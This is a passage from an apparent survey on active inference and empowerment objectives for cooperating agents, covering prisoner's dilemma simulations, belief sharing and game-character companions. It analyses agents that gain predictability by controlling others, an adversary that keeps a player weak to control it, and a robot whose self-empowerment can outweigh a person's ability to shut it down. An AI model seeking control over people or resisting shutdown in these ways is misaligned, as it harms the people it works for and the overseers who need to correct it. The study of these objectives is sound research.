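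To calculate surprise exactly, the robot has to add up every hidden cause that could have produced the observation. That is easy with two causes and hopeless in a realistic world. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprise:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − log₂ p(o).

Here s is the hidden state of the world, q(s) is the agent's belief about it (a set of probabilities), and p(s|o) is the belief that perfect reasoning would lead to. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so F can't fall below the surprise. The same quantity can take a form that avoids the impossible sum:

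F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[log₂ p(o|s)],

where E_q is an average over the agent's belief. The first term measures how far the belief has moved from what the agent expected beforehand, and the second how well the belief explains the observation.

After the robot hears noise, perfect reasoning puts the probability of a busy corridor at one-half.

| Robot's belief that the corridor is busy | Free energy after noise |
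|---|---|
| One-quarter (it ignores the noise) | 1.60 bits |
| One-half (correct) | 1.42 bits |
| Certain | 2.42 bits |

The robot can lower its free energy by correcting its belief, but only to 1.42 bits. To lower it further, the robot has to hear something less surprising, so it might move somewhere quieter or make the corridor quieter. When it hears silence, its free energy is 0.68 bits whether the corridor is empty or the robot has disabled everyone in it, provided that its model and beliefs are the same in both cases.

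In thermodynamics, free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, and it limits how much work a system can do. Variational free energy has a similar form. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, write it as an "energy" minus an entropy. This "energy" is the average of −log p(o,s), which measures improbability, not physical energy. Chen and Prokopenko add that variational free energy leaves out the energy an agent spends. A robot minimizing it could therefore drain its battery to reduce it by a hundredth of a bit.

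### Expected free energy

When an agent compares plans, it doesn't yet have the observations that would follow. It therefore scores each plan π by its expected free energy, and lower scores are better:

G(π) = D[q(o|π) ‖ p*(o)] + E_q[H(o|s)].

The first term, risk, is the distance between the observations the agent predicts under the plan and those it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is how uncertain its observations would remain even if it knew the hidden state. *Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller version that also rewards plans from which the agent would learn how its observations depend on hidden states.

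The preference distribution p*(o) encodes the agent's goals. Active inference treats preferences as prior beliefs, so an agent that wants to be warm has a model in which it is usually warm, and it acts to make that true. An agent that prefers to see a green lamp three-quarters of the time and a red one otherwise has p*(green) = 0.75 and p*(red) = 0.25.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
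| Watch a lamp that is always green | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 bits |
| Watch a lamp that shows whether a door is locked, with both colors equally likely | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 bits |
| Watch a broken lamp that picks a color at random | 0.21 | 1 | 1.21 bits |

The agent chooses the lamp that shows the state of the door. It will see more red than it prefers, but it will also gain one bit of information about the door. The broken lamp shows the same mix of colors but gives it no information.

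The free-energy minimum depends on the agent's preferences. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent without preferences minimizes free energy when its beliefs fit the world, but an agent with preferences must also get the observations it prefers.

### Where another agent enters

One way to represent another agent in the formulas is as a hidden cause. In the model by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, each player separately estimates how inclined every other player is to cooperate, and updates these estimates after seeing their moves.

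The other agent is then a source of surprise too. If A believes that B cooperates nine times in ten, A's surprise is 3.32 bits when B defects and 0.15 bits when B cooperates. But A would be just as surprised by cooperation if it expected B to defect nine times in ten, so being able to predict B gives A no reason to want B to do well.

A gains such a reason only if the preference distribution includes B's welfare. For instance, A may prefer to observe that B has been paid. Including B's moves isn't enough, because A may care about them only for their effect on its own payoff.

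### The prisoner's dilemma in terms of free energy

Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré turn the payoffs g of a game into preferences with the formula

p*(o) = e^g(o) / Σ e^g,

where the sum covers all the outcomes. The table applies it to the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The last column adds the other player's payoff to the agent's own at full weight.

| Agent's move, other's move | Preference from own payoff only | Preference from both payoffs |
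|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 11.7% | 57.0% |
| Cooperate, defect | 0.6% | 21.0% |
| Defect, cooperate | 86.2% | 21.0% |
| Defect, defect | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Taken literally, the self-interested agent expects to spend 86 percent of its time exploiting a cooperator.

Suppose it believes that the other will cooperate with probability b. The logarithm of each preference is the payoff minus a constant, so the agent can compare its moves by their expected payoffs. Cooperating is worth 3b and defecting 5b + (1 − b), or 1 + 4b. With nothing left to learn, neither move offers more information than the other. The expected free energy of defecting is therefore lower by

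(1 + 4b) − 3b = 1 + b.

This is at least 1 whatever the agent believes, so defection always scores better. (The unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits, because the formula uses natural logarithms.)

Active inference agents usually choose at random, with better-scoring moves more likely. If b is one-half and the agent uses the scores unscaled, it defects about 82 percent of the time. If it multiplies them by four, it defects more than 99 percent of the time. The remaining cooperation comes from the randomness, not from any concern for the other player.

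Now let the agent add the other player's payoff with weight w. Cooperating scores better if

w > (1 + b) / (4 − b).

This gives the earlier thresholds of one-quarter when the other agent is certain to defect (b = 0) and two-thirds when it is certain to cooperate (b = 1). An agent with a weight of one-half cooperates only if it thinks the other has less than a two-thirds chance of cooperating. Trust makes this agent less cooperative, because defecting gains it more when the other cooperates.

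Both kinds of agent minimize expected free energy correctly and differ only in the preferences that a designer or evolution has given them. The players in the model by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not know one another's payoffs, so a designer who wanted the second kind of agent would also have to supply those payoffs or let it infer them.

This calculation covers a single round, and repeated play could change the result.

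### The case for cooperation

Some researchers nevertheless expect free-energy minimizers to cooperate. When two agents interact, each is part of the other's environment. If they learn to model each other, each becomes easier for the other to predict. If they also share their beliefs, each can use the other's observations, and their combined surprise falls.

Friston, Parr and colleagues develop this argument with three simulated sentinels that sit back to back and watch for a visitor, which may be a friend or a predator. Each sees about a third of the horizon and hears the others announce their beliefs. An agent combines these announcements with its own evidence, roughly by multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them. If all the agents do this, they reach a consensus that minimizes their joint free energy. The third sentinel knew where the visitor was well before seeing it, because the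 first had announced the location. Without communication, the third sentinel was unsure until the fifth time step.

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston and others, 2022) had already described a larger ambition, a common network in which people and machines share beliefs. It says this collective intelligence would rest on "shared narratives and goals". Shared goals would remove much of the conflict that makes cooperation difficult.

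The sentinels have no conflict either. They look around purely to gain information, and none of them benefits if another is wrong. They control only where they look, and they announce their beliefs automatically, so they cannot lie or stay silent. The simulation is good evidence that honest agents with a common problem benefit from talking, but it doesn't show that an agent would choose to be honest if it could gain by lying.

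Individual agents also do not pursue lower joint free energy. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that each agent can be at a minimum of its own free energy while the group is not. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who always defect can predict each other perfectly, and neither can improve its own score by changing its move alone. Yet their combined expected free energy is 4 nats higher than if both cooperated, since each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

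### When shared beliefs are wrong

Agents can also agree on something false. Suppose two agents have heard the same rumor and each thinks the odds are 2 to 1 that an object is in the left room. If each keeps treating the other's belief as new evidence, the odds rise to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 256 to 1, although nobody has looked.

*Belief sharing* (Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this effect in simulated agents searching for an object. Two agents that could gather no new evidence grew steadily more confident in their initial guess. In another run, four agents started out convinced that the object was in a certain place. Each eventually went there and failed to see it, but the other agents' beliefs kept outweighing its own observation.

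Both problems disappeared when the agents shared only what their latest observations implied, leaving out their earlier beliefs. Over all starting positions, however, the two methods found the object about equally often, and both did better than not communicating. Sharing beliefs therefore helped overall but did harm when the agents began with the same mistake. *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference* applies a related idea to psychiatry. It models two people who come to share a delusion when each one's influence on the other outweighs their senses and prior expectations.

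Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2019) propose in *A World unto Itself* that people want to share beliefs because humans have evolved an "adaptive prior for alignment", a built-in expectation that their minds resemble other people's, and that people communicate to gather evidence for it. The paper argues that cooperative communication "follows from, and only from" this prior, which natural selection may have favored because our ancestors had to find food together.

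They cite evidence that this motive is separate from the ability to communicate. Apes raised by humans sometimes point things out to people, but only to have them fetched. Human infants also point to share their interest in something, and are dissatisfied if an adult ignores it. This evidence supports the idea of a special human motive, but doesn't establish that the motive takes the form of a prior belief.

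Vasil and colleagues add in a footnote that, on one view, alignment may be the only solution for interacting free-energy minimizers. If so, these agents wouldn't need a special prior to become aligned. But agents with aligned beliefs can still be in conflict, as the two habitual defectors show.

### Predictability through power

An agent can also make others predictable by controlling them. In the example with two switches and one lamp, A's surprise falls to zero whether A agrees on a plan with B or tapes down B's switch.

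Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues (2025) describe social power in these terms in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, arguing that an agent seeking empowerment will try to make parts of other agents "more predictable and useful" to itself, often by aligning their models of the world with its own. Powerful agents can do this through what the paper calls scripts, such as social norms and popular narratives, which tell people what to expect and how to behave. By shaping their surroundings, they can reduce their own uncertainty while increasing other people's.

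The paper measures agreement between two agents by the divergence between their beliefs, which is zero when they agree completely. It compares each agent's final belief with its initial one to find out who gave way. Suppose A starts 90 percent sure that a new rule is fair and B only 10 percent sure.

| Where both end up | How far A moved | How far B moved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% sure | 0.74 bits | 0.74 bits |
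| 85% sure | 0.02 bits | 2.24 bits |

A and B agree completely in both outcomes, but in the second, nearly all the change was in B's beliefs. Albarracin and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of A's greater social power. It may also mean that A had better evidence, as when a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis. The measure can't distinguish these cases without information about why B changed its mind.

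Norms can influence actions directly as well. In the paper's formula, the probability of a plan π after a social cue o is proportional to

exp(−G(π) + log P(o|π)),

where P(o|π) is high if the cue suggests that π is the expected thing to do. A cue can therefore make an agent follow a plan that its own expected free energy would have ruled out. This could help two strangers pass in a corridor, or help whoever controls the signs to keep one of them out.

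In Albarracin and colleagues' account, a confident leader who makes its intentions clear can reduce its followers' uncertainty without coercing them, so not all influence is domination. But the published version of *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* warns that free-energy minimizers may settle into equilibria where a few agents control the rest and leave them worse off. The account is theoretical and contains no simulation, so it shows that the mathematics allows domination but not how often it would occur.

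### The dark room

An agent can also avoid surprise by avoiding other agents, since they make life unpredictable. This is an example of what critics call the dark-room problem. A dark, silent room offers almost no surprises, so an agent that minimizes surprise should apparently go in alone and never leave.

Friston, Thornton and Clark give the standard reply, that surprise depends on the agent's model. The observations in a dark room have low entropy, H(o), but the agent minimizes H(o|m), its average surprise under its model m. If the model gives darkness a probability of one in a hundred, every dark moment carries 6.64 bits of surprise. A room with four scenes, each given a probability of nearly one-quarter, carries only about 2 bits per moment. Animals adapted to caves have models that give darkness a high probability, so it carries little surprise for them.

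By the same reasoning, an agent that expects company will find solitude surprising and look for others, while one that expects solitude will avoid them. The reply to the dark-room problem relies on giving the agent a suitable preference, so it cannot show that minimizing surprise alone makes an agent sociable.

A second reply relies on curiosity. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues that minimizing prediction error over the long term leads agents to explore. This could draw an agent toward others whose behavior it doesn't yet understand. But the attraction fades once there is nothing more to learn, and an agent can learn a great deal about people without helping them, as a spy does.

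In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) object that appeals to self-prediction can explain anything. On this account, people give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds, and seek company because their brains expect not to be alone. Sun and Firestone think such explanations are either false or trivially true.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that ordinary explanations are circular too, since saying that people give because they want to be charitable explains little. They argue that active inference can go further by describing how people acquire goals, for example from parents or through habit, and when they give them up. In their account, people act on "optimistic" predictions. For example, predicting that they will soon have eaten drives them to find food.

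Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, respond that a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what somebody wants, so the account still relies on desires. They also imagine a room that supplies food, water and warmth automatically. Most people would still leave it, so bodily needs can't be the whole explanation.

Psychologists cannot directly inspect a person's priors, so a theorist can always propose a prior that fits the behavior. Designers of artificial agents face this problem less because they can write down the preference distribution in advance and test what follows. If the agent gives its resources away, they can check whether the distribution already included someone else's welfare.

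## Active inference agents in social dilemmas and joint tasks

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an active inference agent that cares only about its own payoff will usually defect, whatever it believes about the other player. Over many rounds, it can learn how its partner responds. In some simulations, such agents end up cooperating, but this depends heavily on the partner.

### Two copies that learn to cooperate

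In *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Demekas, Heins and Klein (2023) had two identical agents play each other repeatedly. An agent scores 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, and 1 for being exploited. Each agent's preferences reflect only its own payoffs, and it looks one round ahead. It keeps a table of how likely the other is to cooperate, given the outcome of the last round and the move it is considering. Every entry starts at one-half. After each round, the agent adjusts the entry it just tested by an amount that depends on its learning rate. It always makes the move with the lower expected free energy.

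The two agents go through three phases:

1. **Both defect.** With even odds that the other will cooperate, defecting has an expected payoff of 3 and cooperating 2.
2. **Both switch back and forth.** After enough mutual defection, both try cooperating. But neither has yet learned what happens if it defects right after mutual cooperation, so both try that too, and they end up back at mutual defection.
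3. **Both cooperate for good.** Each has learned that defecting after mutual cooperation leads to mutual defection.

The first switch happens because the agents are optimistic about moves they haven't tried. In this model, an agent scores a move by adding its expected payoff to the entropy of the predicted outcome (in nats). Untried cooperation scores 2.69, from an expected payoff of 2 and an entropy of 0.69. The score for defecting falls as the other agent keeps defecting, and it drops below 2.69 once the agent thinks the other has less than about a 14 percent chance of cooperating. At a learning rate of 0.3, this takes about nine rounds. A higher learning rate makes both switches happen sooner but doesn't change their order.

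A more pessimistic agent would never come to cooperate. By the same formula, if it initially expected the other to return its cooperation less than about 23 percent of the time, cooperating would always score worse than defecting. The result therefore depends on the uniform starting beliefs.

Each agent also plays against an identical agent with the same experience, so the two always make the same move. Each agent's table records this match as an effect of its own move, although neither agent can see what the other is about to do.

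When the learning rates differ, the faster learner tries cooperating while the slower one is still defecting. The faster learner is exploited and becomes less willing to try again, and the slower one learns that defecting is rewarded. Unless they happen to cooperate in the same round, both keep defecting. Cooperation is generally more likely when the rates are close, although the pattern is irregular. If the agents choose partly at random, they reach cooperation for more combinations of rates, because a chance move can break a run of defections.

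### Partners that respond differently

In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) tested similar agents against other kinds of partners, using the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One partner was tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

Their results suggest that the short-sighted copies sustained cooperation by making the same moves rather than by reciprocating. Without noise, agents that looked one round ahead earned 2.98 points per round against each other, almost the full reward for mutual cooperation. Against tit-for-tat they earned only 1.04, close to the score for constant mutual defection. Tit-for-tat punishes a defection one round later, too late for a one-round planner to take into account. Agents that looked three rounds ahead earned 2.97 against it.

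The same agents cooperate less with a partner they can exploit. Win-stay lose-shift, another fixed strategy, repeats its move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If its opponent always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting. The defector earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, while its partner averages half a point. With any noise, Mahadew and Shock's agents learned to exploit this partner. Their scores stayed high, but mutual cooperation collapsed. Demekas and colleagues' agents learn win-stay lose-shift by playing against copies of themselves, so they could also be exploited if they stopped learning.

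In the main experiment, noise flipped each intended move with a fixed probability. Mahadew and Shock compared agents that treat every move as intended with agents that infer what their partner meant to do. Agents that infer intent can attribute a defection to an accident and forgive it.

At 5 percent noise, the agents that inferred intentions cooperated with each other more than the literal-minded ones did over 5,000 rounds. Their cooperation collapsed between 10 and 15 percent noise, and only a quarter of rounds ended in mutual cooperation. Accidents alone don't explain the collapse, because 15 percent noise would still have left 72 percent of rounds mutually cooperative if both agents had always meant to cooperate.

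The agents could still recognize accidents at 15 percent noise. They could forgive up to two defections in five rounds, and a partner that intended to cooperate would stay within that limit 97 percent of the time. But some accidents still led to retaliation, which made each agent less confident that the other would keep cooperating. An agent gave a cooperative partner a 61 percent chance of remaining cooperative for the next five rounds at 10 percent noise, but only a 26 percent chance at 15 percent noise. Real hostility was then the more likely explanation for defections, so both agents retaliated.

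This collapse didn't happen against tit-for-tat, since a fixed strategy has no confidence to lose. The comparison between the two kinds of agent isn't entirely fair, because Mahadew and Shock gave the noise level only to the agents that infer intentions. This doesn't affect the finding that two agents can each be right about the other's intentions and still end up in a feud.

### Separate beliefs about each player

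In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' model, each agent keeps a separate estimate of every other player, so it can carry what it has learned about a particular player into a new game. They used this to study what happens when the game changes, running 500 rounds of Chicken followed by 500 of the Stag Hunt, with two or three players, and repeating each version 50 times. These experiments did not include the prisoner's dilemma.

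In Chicken, the players usually reached a Nash equilibrium in which one defected and the others gave way. As play settled into this pattern, the group's total expected free energy fell in the two-player game but rose in the three-player game, because two of the three players had to accept the worse role. A group's total expected free energy can therefore rise even when each member chooses moves to minimize its own.

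In the three-player Stag Hunt, all three players hunted the stag in every run when two hunters were enough to catch it, but none did when all three were needed. The payoffs explain much of this. If a player thinks each of the others has the same chance of joining, hunting the stag is the better choice when that chance is above 19 percent if two hunters are enough, but it has to be above 71 percent if all three are needed. The players had just come from a game of Chicken in which one of them kept defecting, so the two who had given way had little reason to be that confident.

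Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They removed the extra payoff for defecting while the others hunted, which helped a minority of groups. Starting with a period in which two hunters were enough worked better, because the players learned to trust one another before the hunt required all three. Agents may therefore fail to cooperate even when their interests largely coincide, and their history can matter as much as their objective.

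*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, a theoretical paper from 2026, defines a free energy for a coalition as a whole, including a term for synergy among its members. A designer could train agents to minimize such a quantity, but the agents' objectives would then no longer be egoistic.

### Giving an agent concern for its partner

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, added such concern directly. Their agents score each move by

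G = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other,

where G_self is the negative of the agent's own expected payoff and G_other the negative of its partner's. An agent with λ = 0 is entirely selfish, and one with λ = 1 considers only its partner's payoff. The paper calls λ "empathy", but it is a fixed weight that the designers choose, and the agents don't share each other's feelings in any sense.

The agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Some inferred their partner's character, including its level of empathy, from its past moves. The others used a simpler prediction based on the payoffs and how often they themselves had cooperated. The table gives the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated, for pairs with the same λ.

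| λ of both agents | Without inference | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.40 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.50 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

The threshold is close to what the payoffs imply. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, cooperating beats defecting by 5λ − p − 1 points, so the earlier thresholds of one-quarter and two-thirds correspond to λ values of 0.2 and 0.4. Because the agents choose partly at random, cooperation rises steeply around the threshold instead of jumping from zero to 100 percent.

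When only one agent has empathy, the other exploits it. An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that defected, and earned 4.99 points less per round than its partner. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the empathic agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated. Its empathy is fixed, so learning about its partner can't reduce it. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on how much empathy the partner seems to have, but they have not yet built this.

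Better prediction did not make selfish agents cooperate. Two agents with λ = 0 never both cooperated, with or without inference, while two agents with λ = 0.6 and the same ability to infer both cooperated in 95 percent of rounds.

Near the threshold, inference raised mutual cooperation. Albarracin and colleagues call the effect modest, which fits their test with a partner whose λ was always 0.7, where the increase was at most about 6 percentage points. But when both agents had a λ of 0.40, the increase was nearly 25 points.

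The formula suggests that inference had the larger effect because it made the agents less trusting. As in the single-round game, such an agent cooperates less when it expects its partner to cooperate, and the simpler prediction tends to overestimate how often the partner will. An agent with λ = 0.40 that correctly predicted a partner like itself would cooperate about 74 percent of the time. Two such agents would both cooperate in about 55 percent of rounds, close to the 53 percent in the simulation.

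The threshold is less certain for agents with unequal empathy. In two of the paper's tests, an agent with λ = 0.2 faced a partner with λ = 0.7, and neither used inference. Mutual cooperation was 49 percent in one test and 1.8 percent in the other.

Looking further ahead increased cooperation only if the partner reciprocated. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47 percent of the time when it looked one round ahead and 95 percent when it looked two rounds ahead. Against an equally empathic partner that looked only one round ahead, extending the agent's horizon to three rounds reduced mutual cooperation from 19.5 to 14.1 percent. That partner's next move hardly depended on whether the agent had cooperated, so cooperating did little to encourage future cooperation.

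Albarracin and colleagues also tried agents that valued their partner's losses. Pairs of these agents defected in every round, and purely selfish pairs did so in 99.9 percent of rounds. The prisoner's dilemma therefore can't distinguish a purely selfish agent from one that values its partner's losses.

### Agents that already share a goal

Inferring what a partner intends is much more useful when both agents want the same outcome. In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) placed two agents at opposite ends of a small maze with a red button and a blue button. The agents succeeded if both went to the same button.

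In the first simulation, neither agent starts with a preferred color. Each watches where the other goes, updates its belief about their joint goal, and moves accordingly. After a few early failures, they usually settle on one color and keep choosing it. When Maisto and colleagues prevented the agents from inferring goals from each other's positions, they succeeded far less often, even though they still found out after each attempt whether they had succeeded. In the prisoner's dilemma, inference did not help two selfish agents cooperate, because each could predict its partner correctly and still do better by defecting.

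In the second simulation, a leader knows which color is correct and a follower does not. The leader can take a three-step route through the middle of the maze, which leads toward both buttons and reveals the leader's choice only at the last step. It can also take a five-step route around the edge, which makes its destination clear much earlier. Leaders mostly took the long route at first. By about the tenth attempt, when followers had become more certain of the goal, leaders were more likely to take the short one. Maisto and colleagues report that people behave similarly in a comparable task.

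The information-seeking part of expected free energy normally rewards an agent for reducing its own uncertainty, yet here the leader reduces the follower's. This happens because the designers represented the joint goal as a single variable in the leader's model, covering what both agents will do. If red is correct, the leader initially gives equal odds to "both press red" and "I press red and my partner presses blue". The leader presses red in both cases, so all its uncertainty about the joint goal concerns the follower. It resolves that uncertainty by showing the follower where to go.

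The leader also needs the follower to succeed, since it wins only if both press the right button. If it won when the follower chose the wrong button, it might do better by taking a misleading route. Maisto and colleagues leave competitive tasks to future work, so their results show that these agents can signal honestly when doing so helps them win, but not that they would do so otherwise.

### Keeping a preferred distance

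Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2023), in *Collective behavior from surprise minimization*, applied the same framework to groups of 50 moving agents, like fish in a school. Each agent senses the average distance to its neighbors in four directions and how fast that distance is changing. Its model of the world includes the expectation that the distance will return to a fixed value. When the distance doesn't change as expected, the agent turns to correct the error. With only one direction to sense, its change of heading is

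precision × (observed rate of change − expected rate of change) × direction to its neighbors.

The precision is the agent's estimate of how reliable its senses are. If its neighbors move away faster than it expects, the difference is positive and the agent turns toward them, but if they approach too fast, it turns away.

These agents travel together in one direction, circle a common center or form a disordered swarm, depending on what they assume about the noise in their senses. Over much of the range tested, groups are more likely to circle when their agents assume less noise. But groups tend to break up when the agents assume too little or too much.

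A few agents can also lead the rest. Heins and colleagues gave some agents the additional expectation that their distance to a target would shrink to zero. The more of these informed agents there were, the more often the group reached the target. The others had no information about the target and followed by trying to stay at the expected distance from other agents.

The agents are coordinating, but it is less clear that they are cooperating. Each one helps its neighbors maintain the distance they expect as a by-product of maintaining its own. Their goals conflict little because they all expect the same distance. If one agent expected its neighbors to be close and another expected them to be far away, the first would chase the second, even though both were minimizing surprise correctly.

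Heins and colleagues say the group patterns emerge "without explicitly building behavioral rules or goals into individual agents," but the expected distance works very much like a goal. An agent with no expectation about its neighbors would have no prediction error to correct, and so no reason to stay with them.

### How much depends on free energy

Much of this behavior would appear in other agents with the same preferences. Heins and colleagues show that their rule for turning has the same form as the attraction and repulsion in older models of flocking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the preference part of their agents' score is equivalent to expected utility, the average payoff that game theorists usually assume players maximize. Albarracin and colleagues say that their separation between predicting a partner and caring about it "is not a peculiarity of the free-energy formulation."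 They see the advantage of active inference as expressing payoffs, concern for others and the value of information in a single quantity.

The cooperation in Demekas and colleagues' model is a partial exception. With their payoffs, untried cooperation has an expected payoff of 2, the same as mutual defection. An agent that maximized only its expected payoff would therefore keep defecting as long as it thought the other might cooperate. The entropy in the free-energy score makes the model's agents try cooperating. But whether entropy is needed depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, untried cooperation has an expected payoff of 1.5 and mutual defection gives 1, so two copies of an agent that maximized only expected payoff would also switch to cooperating once each thought the other had less than a one-in-eight chance of cooperating.

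The information-seeking terms have a clearer effect. At 10 percent noise, Mahadew and Shock's agents that infer intentions reached about 70 percent mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. Without those terms, neither kind of agent exceeded 20 percent at any appreciable noise level. An agent that expects to gain by defecting has to cooperate for a while to discover that its partner will cooperate in return, and the information-seeking terms give it a reason to do so. In the maze, removing the corresponding term made leaders signal less and slowed the pair's improvement.

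Other learning agents can also have a bonus for informative actions, and would probably benefit in the same way. A leader that planned only for the best chance of success might also take the longer route, if it could predict how the follower would interpret its movements. Curiosity does not in itself favor cooperation, because an agent that explores how its partner responds may discover either a tit-for-tat player worth cooperating with or a win-stay lose-shift player it can exploit.

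## Agents that maximize someone else's empowerment

In Capdepuy's example of a well that nobody can leave without help, an agent A that maximizes its own empowerment one step ahead has no reason to pull B out. If A maximizes B's empowerment instead, it pulls B out, because B has no empowerment in the well and 1 bit outside it. Only A's objective differs between the two cases, as with the altruistic pendulum that helped its partner get upright.

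An other-directed objective can also make agents defer too much. If agent A maximizes B's empowerment, it never enters the bathroom with room for one, because B would then have to wait. If B likewise maximizes A's empowerment, both stand outside the empty bathroom indefinitely, and each keeps 1 bit of control that it never uses.

A helper needs to know more than an egoist does, because it has to estimate what B can do, what B can perceive and how the world responds to B's actions. But it doesn't have to know what B wants. This is the main attraction of the approach, since people's goals are hard to infer and sometimes change.

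Empowering B is different from having influence over B. Transfer empowerment measures the influence:

T = max I(A's actions; B's later observations).

B's own empowerment is calculated from B's actions, whereas A's transfer empowerment over B is calculated from A's. A jailer has high transfer empowerment over a prisoner who has little empowerment. Shah and colleagues make this distinction for their altruistic agents, which maximize the other agent's control, not their own influence over that agent. Van der Heiden and colleagues rewarded teammates for potential influence, which is a kind of transfer empowerment, so the reward would not by itself give an agent a reason to help anyone.

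### A companion and an adversary from one formula

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton combined these quantities to control a computer character that accompanies a player through a dungeon. Their paper, *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, gives the companion this score:

α_P × player's empowerment + α_T × transfer empowerment + α_C × companion's own empowerment.

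The transfer term measures how much the companion could affect what the player perceives. Guckelsberger and colleagues settled by trial and error on weights of 0.5 for the player, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion. On each turn, the companion chooses the action with the highest expected score, allowing for the player's possible next actions.

A dead player has no empowerment, so the companion shoots an enemy that is about to kill the player. It does this at any positive weight on the player's empowerment, even if the enemy is no danger to the companion. It also stands diagonally from the player where possible, because standing directly in front would block one of the player's moves. If it maximized only its own empowerment, it would stay in the middle of a room and not follow the player into a narrow corridor. The transfer term makes it follow, because it can't affect the player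 from far away.

When enemies threaten both characters at once and the player can survive a hit, the companion dodges first and lets the player take the hit. It then kills the player's attacker, and finally its own. But if the next hit would kill the player, the companion saves the player and dies. This is altruism by the biologists' definition, and it happens because the player's empowerment counts two and a half times as much as the companion's own.

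The formula needed two additions before it worked well. In many games, an injured character can do everything a healthy one can until it dies, so a companion looking only two moves ahead ignored injuries that were not immediately fatal. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore treated a character's actions as more likely to fail as its health declined. The companion also tended to flee from the player, because it treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. The researchers fixed this with a "trust" rule, under which the companion's predictions exclude player actions that would probably kill it. They argue that supportive behavior strictly requires some coordination of this kind, so counting the player's empowerment was not enough by itself.

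These results come from scenarios that the researchers designed, with no human players. They show that the formula can lead an agent to help, but not how often it would do so in other games.

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) turned the companion into an adversary by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight. In the standard version, the weights were 0.5 for the adversary's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer. With a long-range weapon, this adversary stayed in its part of the arena and shot the player only if the player came in. When the player's weight was −1 and the adversary's own weight was almost zero, it chased the player instead.

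On a platform surrounded by lava, an adversary pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When the researchers gave it the ability to heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player just enough to prevent death, leaving the player too weak to return to the platform. Keeping the player alive increased the adversary's own empowerment because it could control a living player, although an observer who looked only at the player's health could have mistaken the healing for kindness. When the researchers lowered the weight on the adversary's own empowerment, it let the player die.

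The weight on transfer empowerment is positive for both the companion and the adversary, because each must be able to affect the player. Like Jaques and colleagues' influence reward, this term doesn't distinguish helping from bullying.

### A replacement for the three laws of robotics

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot must not injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) object that a word like "harm" is ambiguous even to lawyers, and that robots perceive the world very differently from people. They propose that robots maximize three quantities instead.

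| What the law asks for | Quantity the robot maximizes | Whose actions | Whose later observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect people | Human empowerment | The person's | The person's |
| Obey people | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's |
| Protect itself | Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's |

In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but can't damage the robot. The person has the most empowerment when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. This gives the robot a reason to block the beam, but only when the person is close enough to use the opening. The robot also has a reason not to stand right beside the person, where it would be in the way.

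The transfer term here measures the person's influence on the robot, the opposite direction from the dungeon companion's. Salge and Polani prefer this direction because control over a shared part of the world is limited, so a robot that sought influence over a person could have an incentive to take control away from that person.

This term rewards consistency, which is weaker than obedience. A robot that always turned left when told to turn right would score as well as one that obeyed. Salge and Polani hope that people could learn how such a robot responds and then direct it with gestures.

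The three terms can also conflict. In another simulation, the robot switches off whenever it comes too close to a person. At the edge of the shutdown zone, the person can stop the robot by moving, which raises transfer empowerment but starts to reduce the robot's own empowerment. Asimov's laws settle such conflicts by strict priority, but in a weighted sum a large gain for the robot can outweigh a small loss for the person. For their game companion, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton suggest a ranked version that puts the player's empowerment first, then transfer empowerment, then the companion's own. Salge and Polani don't present their proposal as a complete account of ethical behavior, and their simulations are only proofs of principle.

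### Help without guessing the goal

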